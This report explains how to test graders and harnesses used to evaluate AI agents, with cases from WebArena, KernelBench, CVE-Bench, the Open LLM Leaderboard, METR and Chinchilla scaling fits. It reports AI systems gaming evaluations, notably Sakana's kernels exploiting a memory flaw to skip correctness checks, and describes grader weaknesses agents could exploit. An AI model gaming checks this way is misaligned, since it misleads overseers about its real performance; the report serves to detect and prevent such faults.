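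Anthropic's regression suites do a similar job, using tasks that an agent already passes nearly 100% of the time. The team runs them continuously to detect any decline. A score could drop because the agent got worse or because the evaluation broke. If the stored reference solutions start failing at the same time, the evaluation is the more likely cause.

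## How is a grader tested before it is trusted?

Grading a reference solution and an empty answer tests a grader on one good output and one very bad one. Models produce many outputs in between, such as correct answers in odd formats and programs that work on only some inputs. To test a grader on these, developers collect a set of outputs, write down the right verdict for each, and check that the grader returns it. If the grader is an ordinary program, the check runs in seconds, so they can repeat it after every change. This testing would have helped many benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks for agents and found flaws in how seven of them judged outcomes.

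### A test set for a numeric grader

Suppose a task asks for a number to at least two decimal places, and the right answer is 7/16, or 0.4375.

| Output | Right verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4375 | Pass | Exact answer |
| 0.44 | Pass | Rounded as the task allows |
| 14/32 | Pass | Equivalent fraction |
| 0.4 | Fail | Rounded too far |
| −0.4375 | Fail | Wrong sign |
| "The answer cannot be 0.4375" | Fail | Right number in a wrong sentence |
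| "0.25, 0.4375 or 0.5" | Fail | Several answers listed |
| (empty) | Fail | No answer |

A grader that accepts only the exact text "0.4375" rejects the rounded answer and the fraction. CORE-Bench's grader made a similar mistake with rounding. A grader that searches the output for "0.4375" also rejects those two correct answers, and it wrongly accepts the wrong sign, the denial and the list because all three contain the right digits. A grader that takes the last number in the output and allows an error of 0.005 works better, but it still rejects the fraction, which it reads as 32, and accepts the denial. It would also accept the list if the right number came last.

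WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, graded some answers this way, by searching them for the right text. An agent could add irrelevant material or copy out a whole page and still pass. Together with mistakes by a model grader, this inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. The tests in the last three rows of the table would have exposed the weakness, but Zhu and colleagues found it only after WebArena was in wide use.

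A test set also needs outputs that score exactly at any threshold the task sets. METR's faulty tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. If such a task asks for an accuracy of 0.90, the grader should fail 0.89 and pass 0.90 and 0.91, but METR's graders would have failed 0.90. The fault may have been just a ">" where the code needed ">=". Testing with a reference solution could easily miss it, because a good solution usually beats the target comfortably.

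Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. This is apparently the same fault. METR discovered it only after it had lowered models' scores. A test at the threshold would have caught it earlier if the test's author had taken the correct verdicts from the task description. Someone who copied them from the grader's code would have recorded 0.90 as a fail, and the test would have passed despite the bug.

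In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, opportunities for reward hacking, and errors in scoring functions. METR doesn't break these changes down by reason, so the share of original tasks with faulty graders could be anywhere below a third.

### Checking the totals

A harness can grade every output correctly and still calculate the overall score wrongly. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates agents that answer business questions from databases, lists six defects in its scoring code. In three of them, the code divided by the wrong number.

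Suppose an agent receives 100 questions. It answers 40, getting 30 right and 10 wrong, and correctly declines another 50. The run costs $24.

| Measure | Intended calculation | Faulty calculation |
|---|---|---|
| False success rate | 10/40 = 25% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Cost per correct answer | $24/30 = $0.80 | $24/80 = $0.30 |

The faulty false success rate divides by all the questions instead of only those the agent answered. The faulty cost counts the 50 correct refusals as correct answers, which makes an agent that earns its score by declining look better than it should. A developer can catch both errors by running the code on ten invented results, including some refusals, and working out the totals by hand. Without refusals, the faulty and correct calculations would give the same figures.

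*Business Truth* reports six defects, four of which the team found after reporting results internally but before publishing the paper. Two corrections made during the agent's development changed reported values, and the team gave the benchmark a new version number. After each later correction, the team rescored the stored runs and confirmed that measures such as task success and answer accuracy were bit-for-bit identical. Rescoring stored runs is a good way to check that repairing one measure has not broken another, and any team that saves the grader's inputs can do it.

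### Rewriting a correct answer

An invariance test changes something about an output that should not affect the verdict and checks that the verdict stays the same. A tester might reword the sentence around an answer, add spaces, or reorder the members of a set. The tester does not need to know the right answer, because if a grader accepts "7/9" but rejects the same fraction in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use, at least one verdict is wrong. The test for reward leakage, in which the tester changes only a model's chain of thought and grades the episode again, is also an invariance test.

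A few such tests could have prevented one of the largest public grading errors. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models partly by their answers to 1,324 hard math problems. The grader searched each response for a fixed closing sentence, which models had to learn from five examples in the prompt. It then converted the answer to a math expression and compared that with the answer key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at each of the three steps.

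| Step | Model's answer | What the old grader did |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | 5, in a LaTeX box in an ordinary sentence | Found nothing |
| Convert it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read it as 0 |
| Compare it with the key | 0.333333, where the key has 1/3 | Treated them as different |

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the grader with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems. A few models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems. The top 20 for mathematics changed completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top. In the overall ranking, which also covers other subjects, the first four places stayed the same, but many models climbed 200 places or more.

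The errors fell unevenly across models, which the average does not show. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in LaTeX boxes, which the old grader could not read. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. If the new grades are right and the old grader accepted no wrong answers, it had rejected nearly two thirds of the DeepSeek models' correct answers and over half of the Qwen models' correct answers.

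This fault came to light when users reported problems and Hugging Face noticed that Qwen models scored far below their developers' published results. No grader test had caught it, and by then the leaderboard had been ranking models with the old grader since the previous June. Testing the grader on a handful of correct answers rewritten in common formats would have revealed the problem before the first ranking, without needing a model.

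Some people would not call all of these false fails. Zhu and colleagues treat an answer that ignores a stated format as a real failure, and a company that feeds a model's answers into other software might agree. But Hugging Face wanted to know how good the models were at mathematics, and the closing sentence was irrelevant to that. A benchmark could report both results by grading each output with and without the format rule.

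A more lenient grader can also raise scores by accepting wrong answers, and Hugging Face did not report how often Math-Verify does this when it published the new rankings. One example in its announcement shows the new grader reading a boxed answer of 41 as 4. This may be a typing error, but if it is not, the grader could accept 41 on a problem whose answer is 4.

Invariance faults can be much smaller. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, records which statistical method an agent chooses. When an agent repeated part of a method's name, as in "capability_capability_normal", the grader recorded that the agent had declined to choose one. This fault affected the part of the benchmark that tests whether an agent stops when it should, so an agent that carried on could have received credit for stopping. The repeated names appeared in 18 of 1,261 attempts (1.4%), and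 the team corrected them before publication.

### Damaging a correct solution

A mutation test makes a change that *should* affect the verdict. The tester takes a correct solution, introduces one error, and checks that the grader rejects the result. Doing this many times gives a mutation score:

mutation score = damaged versions rejected / damaged versions that are really wrong.

Suppose a tester makes 50 versions of a program, each with a change meant to break it, and 8 still work. If the grader rejects 35 of the other 42, its mutation score is 83%. The remaining 17% estimates the false pass rate only for errors like those the tester introduced, and models may make different ones.

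Whether a grader detects the damage often depends on the inputs it uses. KernelBench tests how well agents write fast kernels, which are small programs that run on a GPU. Its grader runs the agent's kernel and a reference version on the same random numbers and compares the results. For some tasks, the correct output barely changes with these inputs. One task applies softmax, which turns n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and then takes their mean. The result is always 1/n, so a kernel that always returned 1/n would pass. Another task computes relu(x − 2), which is zero whenever x is below 2. If every random x lies between 0 and 1, a kernel that returns only zeros would pass.

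Zhu and colleagues also found a wider problem, which was that KernelBench varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or its layout in memory. They asked the model o3-mini to look for flaws in three kernels for each task in the benchmark's first level, and to write a test for each one it found. They checked these tests by hand, then ran them on a whole published collection of kernels. The proportion of correct kernels was about 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench's grader had reported.

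This method resembles mutation testing but starts from mistakes a model really made, so its estimate is more realistic, though it comes from only one collection. Part of the 31 points may come from a disagreement about the task, since a kernel that works for only one input shape could be acceptable if nobody asked for more. The extra tests came after the benchmark and the kernels were public. Deliberately breaking a few reference kernels so that they failed on other shapes would have exposed the gap earlier.

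Another weakness of KernelBench was that it ran the reference program first, which left the answer in GPU memory, where the agent's kernel could read it. A tester could check for this by submitting a kernel that allocates memory for a result and returns it without computing anything, which the grader should reject every time.

A test can miss a bug when its data are too tidy, as happened with one task in the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. The task is to repair a function that fits a curve through pairs of x and y values, some of which are missing. The correct repair drops a whole pair if either value is missing. An agent instead dropped the missing x values and the missing y values separately. If x is missing in one row and y in another, this leaves two lists of equal length but matches some x values with y values from other rows. The agent's version still passed because, in the benchmark's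 only test for missing data, x and y were missing in the same rows.

A reference solution in *DMAIC-Bench* had a similar gap. It compared each industrial process's average with zero, when it should presumably have used the process's own target. Three control runs passed anyway, because no process in the data was near its target, so both comparisons gave the same answer. Adding one process exactly on target would have revealed the mistake. Another fault was more obvious because it gave a reference solution a score of 0.706 instead of 1.000. Two later reviews, one by an expert working blind, found further errors, all before the results came out.

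The largest of these faults was in CVE-Bench, the cybersecurity benchmark. In one kind of attack, the attacker sends a database a command that makes it pause if a certain condition is true, and the delay reveals information the attacker cannot read directly. To detect such attacks, the grader searched the database's log for the command SLEEP. But the command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. The fault inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

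A mutation test for this grader would take a working attack and move the command to a place where the database never runs it. Zhu and colleagues found the fault by using their checklist to examine whether the state the grader checks for indicates success. They say the correction was made during the benchmark's development, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. Of the faults in well-known benchmarks described here, this is the only one that a systematic review of the grader caught in time. CVE-Bench's grader still had gaps, since CAISI found models passing tasks through vulnerabilities other than the specified one.

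### Comparing a model grader with experts

All of these tests also work on graders that are language models. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The right answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model grader accepted it. On tasks whose right answer is "N/A", the grader accepted an empty reply, and an agent that did nothing could pass 4.4% of the benchmark. The test set for a model grader should therefore include empty and nearly empty replies, along with text written to influence the grader, such as the fixed replies that won chat comparisons.

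Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether WebArena's developers validated this grader. In their main text, they criticise the benchmark for using the grader without validating it, but in their detailed assessment they credit the developers with measuring its accuracy. Even if the developers did measure it, the example shows that a grader can do well on average and still fail at simple addition.

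Testing a grader on a few awkward cases is not enough for open-ended work, because the right verdict may be a matter of judgment. Anthropic recommends comparing model graders closely with human experts. The experts must first agree with each other, and Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also warns that vague grading instructions make a model's judgments inconsistent.

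The simplest measure is agreement, the share of outputs on which the grader and the expert give the same verdict. It can be very misleading. If 95% of the outputs are good, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A chance-corrected agreement score, such as Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Precision and recall show which kind of mistake a grader makes. If its job is to flag faults, precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that it flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

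In the recent τ-bench study, Kirgis and colleagues listed 25 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty. They compared this list with earlier, separate judgments of the same tasks by two models and a team at Amazon. Kappa and the last row of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Reviewer | Agreement | κ | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 82% | 0.64 | 83% | 80% | 0.82 |
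| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 0.60 | 73% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 0.44 | 66% | 92% | 0.77 |
| Flagging every task | 50% | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher than the human team on F1, and GPT-5 seemed not far behind. But a reviewer that flagged every task without reading it would score 0.67, so GPT-5's 0.77 is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa separates the two models more clearly.

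A second model's agreement with a grader adds little if both share a misunderstanding. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other on 40 tasks, more than the 36 on which GPT-5 agreed with the researchers. Seven of Sonnet's nine false alarms were ones GPT-5 also raised, whereas about four would have overlapped if their mistakes had been unrelated. The numbers are small, but they suggest that models can share misunderstandings.

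Graders can also be tested on public test sets. Toloka's *U-MATH / μ-MATH leaderboard* uses μ-MATH, a set of 1,084 solutions written by language models, each of which the grader has to judge. Such a set helps a team choose a grader, but the grader that scores best may still do badly on another model's answers, as Fiedler's biology example showed. The team therefore also needs expert labels for outputs from the models it is comparing.

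The number of labels limits what a test can show. If a grader correctly rejects all of 20 wrong outputs, its false pass rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it rejects all of 100, the upper limit is 3%. A random sample may contain very few wrong outputs if the model is good, so Kirgis and colleagues advise checking a balanced number of outputs from each class.

### Asking the same grader again

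A program gives the same verdict on the same output every time, but a model grader may not. Testers can measure this by grading each output several times. If a grader accepts a particular output 90% of the time, two grades of that output will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

Taking the majority of three readings helps in this case. The output then passes with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

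The vote lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if the output is good, but raises the false pass rate from 90% to 97.2% if it is bad. Repetition therefore reduces random variation but strengthens a consistent bias, such as the preference for long answers that MiniMax found, so consistent grades can still be wrong.

Clearer instructions may help more than voting. Anthropic suggests grading each aspect of an output in a separate model call and letting the grader answer "Unknown" if it lacks the information to decide. The test set should include some outputs for which "Unknown" is the right verdict. Otherwise nobody will notice if the grader never gives that answer, or gives it to avoid hard cases.

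### Using the error rate

Once a team has measured a grader's errors, it may want to correct its scores. One overall error rate is not enough for this. In an example of how to report results honestly, Zhu and colleagues take e, the 11.65% of BIRD's stored queries that were wrong, and estimate the true success rate as

e + (1 − 2e) × observed score.

This gives 69.1% for the leading agent, which scored 74.9%. The correction formula for screening tests, with the false-pass and false-fail rates both set to 11.65%, gives 82.5%. The two calculations move the score in opposite directions because the first assumes that recorded passes and failures are equally likely to be wrong, while the second assumes that the grader misjudges good and bad outputs equally often.

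Neither assumption fits BIRD very well. When a stored answer is wrong, a correct output will usually fail, but an incorrect output will rarely match it and pass. If wrong stored answers caused only false fails, the true score would be 84.8%.

A team can avoid choosing between these assumptions by having experts regrade a random sample of one model's recorded passes and another of its recorded failures. Then

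true rate = observed score × share of passes upheld + (1 − observed score) × share of failures overturned.

If experts upheld 97% of the leading agent's passes and overturned 40% of its failures, for example, its true rate would be about 83%.

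## When does an independent re-implementation expose a mistake?

A second team can check a result by writing the evaluation or analysis again from its description, without copying the original code, and seeing whether it gets the same answer. This helps when nobody can work out the answer by hand, such as which curve best fits thousands of results or how many milliseconds a program should take. Developers can test a grader on examples instead, because a person can work out the right verdict for each one.

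The team runs both versions on the same inputs and saves each version's output at every stage. If the final answers differ, the team compares the saved outputs in order to find the first stage where they differ. Either one version has a mistake there or the description can be read two ways.

The two versions should share their input data, such as the stored grades from one set of attempts, but otherwise stay separate. If they used different attempts, chance differences between the attempts could explain a disagreement. Because the data is shared, the comparison cannot reveal errors in it.

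| What to keep separate | A mistake that sharing it could hide |
|---|---|
| Code | An extra term in a formula |
| Software libraries | A default setting that nobody chose |
| Author | A habit, such as always handling missing values in the same wrong way |
| Reading of the description | Dividing by all the questions instead of only those the agent answered |

The second programmer should also not know the first result. Someone who does may keep looking for mistakes until the two numbers match, and then stop.

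### Tracing METR's extra term

The stray penalty in METR's time-horizon code is a good example of how tracing would work. For a curve with horizon h and slope β, the code should have maximised only the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results. It instead maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β².

Suppose a second team had written the fit from the description. Both versions would start from the same success rates, give each task the same weight, and predict the same chance of success on each task for any trial values of h and β. They would first differ in the quantity they maximise. Apart from a constant factor, the two quantities would differ by a multiple of β², which would nearly identify the mistake.

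The second team could still have repeated the mistake by using a library's default settings. Logistic regression in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, applies a penalty of this kind unless the user turns it off.

METR does not explain how anyone found the penalty, so this case is not evidence that re-implementation works in practice. METR's comparison of two harnesses, published in January 2026, could not have revealed it, presumably because the results from both went through the same curve fit. The penalty lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which are mostly older, so it made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

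In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analyst fit a different statistical model to METR's public data and found that horizons doubled about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate. But the analyst's and METR's estimates of the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, differed widely. For one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes, while the analyst estimated 110 minutes under one definition and 5 minutes under another.

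The 110-minute figure is for a task of average difficulty for its length, while the 5-minute figure is for a task picked at random from tasks of the same length, so unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. The analyst thought METR used roughly the first definition. A reply to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* from METR's side said METR's method was closer to the second, but could not fully explain why the analyst's figure was as low as 5 minutes. The re-implementation showed that readers could interpret "80% horizon" in two ways, which METR could not have learned by rerunning its own code.

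### Chinchilla's implausible precision

The best-documented case of a re-implementation finding a bug concerns scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Developers use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Training a model with N parameters (its adjustable weights) on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a bigger model has to be trained on less data.

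To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models. They concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, and tested this by training a model called Chinchilla. They estimated the balance in three ways. For the third, they fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, E is the lowest loss possible, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. According to this formula, the best model size is proportional to C^a, where C is the compute budget and a = β/(α+β).

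Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to repeat the third estimate. They did not have the data, so they recovered it from a chart in the original paper. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They fitted the same formula to 240 points.

| | Original fit | Epoch AI's fit |
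|---|---|---|
| Exponent a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Width of the 80% interval for a | 0.001 | about 0.05 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The narrow interval was a sign of trouble even without the new fit. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, so making an interval 50 times narrower takes 2,500 (50²) times as many runs. That would be about 600,000 runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

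After Epoch AI published its first version, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors explained the cause. The code searched for the constants that made the formula's errors smallest, and it averaged those errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. In theory, the same constants minimise both the average and the sum. But the average was much smaller, so each step of the search changed it only slightly. The optimiser, the routine that carries out the search, stops when the changes become small enough, so it stopped too early.

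The same fault produced the narrow interval. Hoffmann and colleagues had repeated the fit on many random samples of their data to see how much the answer varied. Each search stopped near its starting point, so the answers were nearly identical and the estimate seemed more precise than it was.

Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the printed paper rounded β to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave the more exact value, 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounding makes the data term about 13% too large. Anyone who used the printed constants would have made poor predictions even with correct code.

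Hoffmann and colleagues had an earlier warning that their third method was off, because the other two gave a = 0.50 and a = 0.49. They noticed that the third method predicted smaller optimal models at large budgets and attributed this to a slight curve in the data. Epoch AI's fit removed the disagreement. Several estimates help only if someone investigates the one that disagrees, and people may stop investigating too soon once they have a plausible explanation.

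The bug did not affect Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods. But the faulty constants were public for two years, and other researchers used them in theories of why scaling laws exist and in studies of how to balance the costs of training and running a model.

### Repeating a flawed method

An earlier scaling law led to more expensive mistakes. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla law, model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

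The 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, also trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained with about the same compute, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, say that the difference between the two laws led to inefficient use of "vast amounts of compute".

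Rewriting the 2020 study from its description would not have prevented this. When Porian and colleagues followed its method closely, they got nearly the same answer. Their exponent a was 0.84 on one dataset, and the original study's was 0.88 before an adjustment lowered it to 0.73. They found the causes by changing the method one step at a time, in a study of more than 900 training runs.

| Method | Exponent a |
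|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate gradually rises, for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the later fall in the learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, without that later fall | 0.50 |

The last layer accounts for much of the computation in a small model and little in a large one, so leaving it out understated the computation by about 90% in the smallest models and 10% in the largest. This changed the slope of the whole trend. The warm-up was also too long for small models, some of which needed fewer training tokens in total than the warm-up used.

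Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the disagreement on how the learning rate decayed during training. Porian and colleagues found that the decay had little effect, and the final row of their results matches the Chinchilla law without it.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They started with the Chinchilla formula and calculated that Kaplan's team would have found an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78 by using small models and not counting the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

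The two teams disagree about how much the other causes matter. Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to how the 2020 study counted parameters. Porian and colleagues find that counting the last layer accounts for only about two fifths of it. Both teams agree that the better exponent is close to 0.5.

Later work supports the Chinchilla ratio too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 Chinchilla models from their published dimensions. With the standard formula, none matched the size reported in the Chinchilla paper, and the largest difference was 15.2%. The best ratio still stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever sizes they used. But they did their fits with Epoch AI's code, so their results would share any bug in it.

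Epoch AI's fit leaves some uncertainty, since it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the second of the three original methods. Other scaling studies can be hard to repeat because many of the more than 50 papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) leave out details a second team would need.

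The ratio also matters less to developers now. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers therefore train small models for much longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Llama-2-7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio and Gemma 2-9B at about 889 times. Those numbers are actually tokens per parameter (for Llama-2-7B, 2 trillion tokens divided by 7 billion parameters is about 290), so they overstate the excess twentyfold.

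### Timing Sakana's kernels again

Sometimes a second team only needs to rewrite the measurement code. On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write GPU kernels. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that its kernels matched or beat the standard versions on 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, and a few kernels were at least 50 times faster. The company also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified. It advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times, and Clark (2025) repeated that claim in *Import AI 401* while also reporting that some kernels had cheated.

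The kernels were public, so outsiders could time them with their own code, and within days they found that some of the results were false. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. In its correction, copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited a reader called @main_horse with testing the kernels. The company said its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

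The exploit appears to be the KernelBench weakness that lets a kernel reuse a correct answer left in the GPU's memory. Such a kernel computes almost nothing, so it looks correct and extremely fast. Sakana could have rerun its own harness many times without noticing, because the old answer would have been there each time.

Sakana apologised and said it had made the harness more robust. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results suggested the real improvement was closer to 10–100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

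The company has since replaced the original announcement with a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reports results from a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Removing the tasks with exploitable flaws reduced the average speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. Some cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. These figures come from a new run with different models, so they do not show how much of the February improvement was real. Sakana's new harness measures running time in several ways and tests each kernel on varied inputs, so it does some of the checking that outsiders did in February.

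### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

A second version exposes a mistake only if it does not contain the same one. Suppose the first version has a particular mistake with probability p, and that when it does, the second version has it too with probability s. The chance that both have it and the comparison misses it is

p × s.

Suppose each programmer makes the mistake 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance s that the second programmer repeats the first one's mistake is also 5%, and the comparison misses the mistake in 0.25% of cases. If a misleading description raises s to 50%, the comparison misses it in 2.5% of cases, ten times as often.

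Engineers of safety-critical systems have long used separately written programs to guard against mistakes. The Airbus A310 controlled its flaps and slats with two such programs, and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Other engineers proposed running several versions and taking a majority vote, which they called N-version programming. Their estimates of its reliability usually assumed that the programs would fail independently.

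*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and gave each program a different acceptance test, so that one shared test would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The students all worked from the same specification, wrote in Pascal and used the same function for comparing decimal numbers.

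The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

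When programs fail on the same input, the harm is greater for a vote than for a comparison, because a comparison still exposes the mistake if their wrong outputs differ. That protection was weak in this experiment because the outputs were yes-or-no values, so two programs that got the same value wrong had to agree. An evaluation score such as 41.3% can take many more values, so two implementations with different bugs would rarely produce the same one, though they easily could if both were based on the same misunderstanding.

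### When models write both versions

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to writing the same program several times. Language models have greatly reduced that cost, and a team can now get a second version of its analysis code from an agent in an afternoon. If a model also wrote the first version, the two may share mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs in different languages and from different agents shared faults, and the researchers traced many of these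 to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Using several versions still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. Just over two thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs. The trios that did fail did so on 416 inputs on average, nearly all of the 429 on which any two programs failed together. This suggests that many of the programs shared the same fault.

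*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement in reliability expected if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30%. Choosing a different model for the second version is therefore worthwhile, though it solves only part of the problem.

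Models also share mistakes when they answer questions, which matters here because a programmer has to interpret a description before writing code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes when it writes the second implementation, but those it does make are more likely to match the first model's.

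In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Investigating every disagreement between the models could still have exposed most of the majority's errors. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine tenths of those the majority got wrong. But this would also have meant checking many questions the majority got right.

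Both missile experiments suggest that programmers should take special care over the difficult and ambiguous parts of a description. Before writing the second version, its author can list every point that seems open to interpretation. The people who designed the evaluation can then settle each one and work out a small example by hand. For METR's 80% horizon, this could be an invented set of ten tasks of equal length, two of them unusually hard, along with the correct answer. Both programs then have to reproduce the hand-calculated answer.

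## What can running one model in two harnesses show?

In cross-harness replication, a team runs the same model on the same tasks in a different harness, with its own prompts, tools and connection to the model, and compares the results. This can reveal a fault in how the original harness ran the model, which a second version of the analysis code usually would miss because it starts from stored grades.

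The two scores will rarely be identical. A bug in either harness can cause the gap, but so can chance or settings that each team chose on purpose.

### Choices and bugs that change a score

Many models run on the servers of a provider, a company that answers requests over the internet and may not be the model's developer. The provider's software also affects the score.

| What differs | A reasonable choice | A bug with a similar effect |
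|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning | The code drops part of the prompt |
| Answer extraction | Requiring a set closing line | The code misses a correct closing line |
| Sampling | A low or high temperature (the randomness in choosing each token) | The chosen temperature never reaches the model |
| Token and time limits | A small or large budget | The provider cuts answers off below the requested limit |
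| Tools | Which text editor the agent gets | The editor fails on valid edits |
| Hardware | How much memory a task gets | A momentary spike in memory use ends the attempt |
| Serving code | Which of a provider's interfaces to use | The harness counts a provider's error message as a wrong answer |

Harnesses can differ even on a simple test. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs that run it. Each uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with the open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread could be due to chance.

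The differences are larger when the model works as an agent. Switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Scores also depend on whether the agent has access to the internet and to a project's later history. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, restricted both on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

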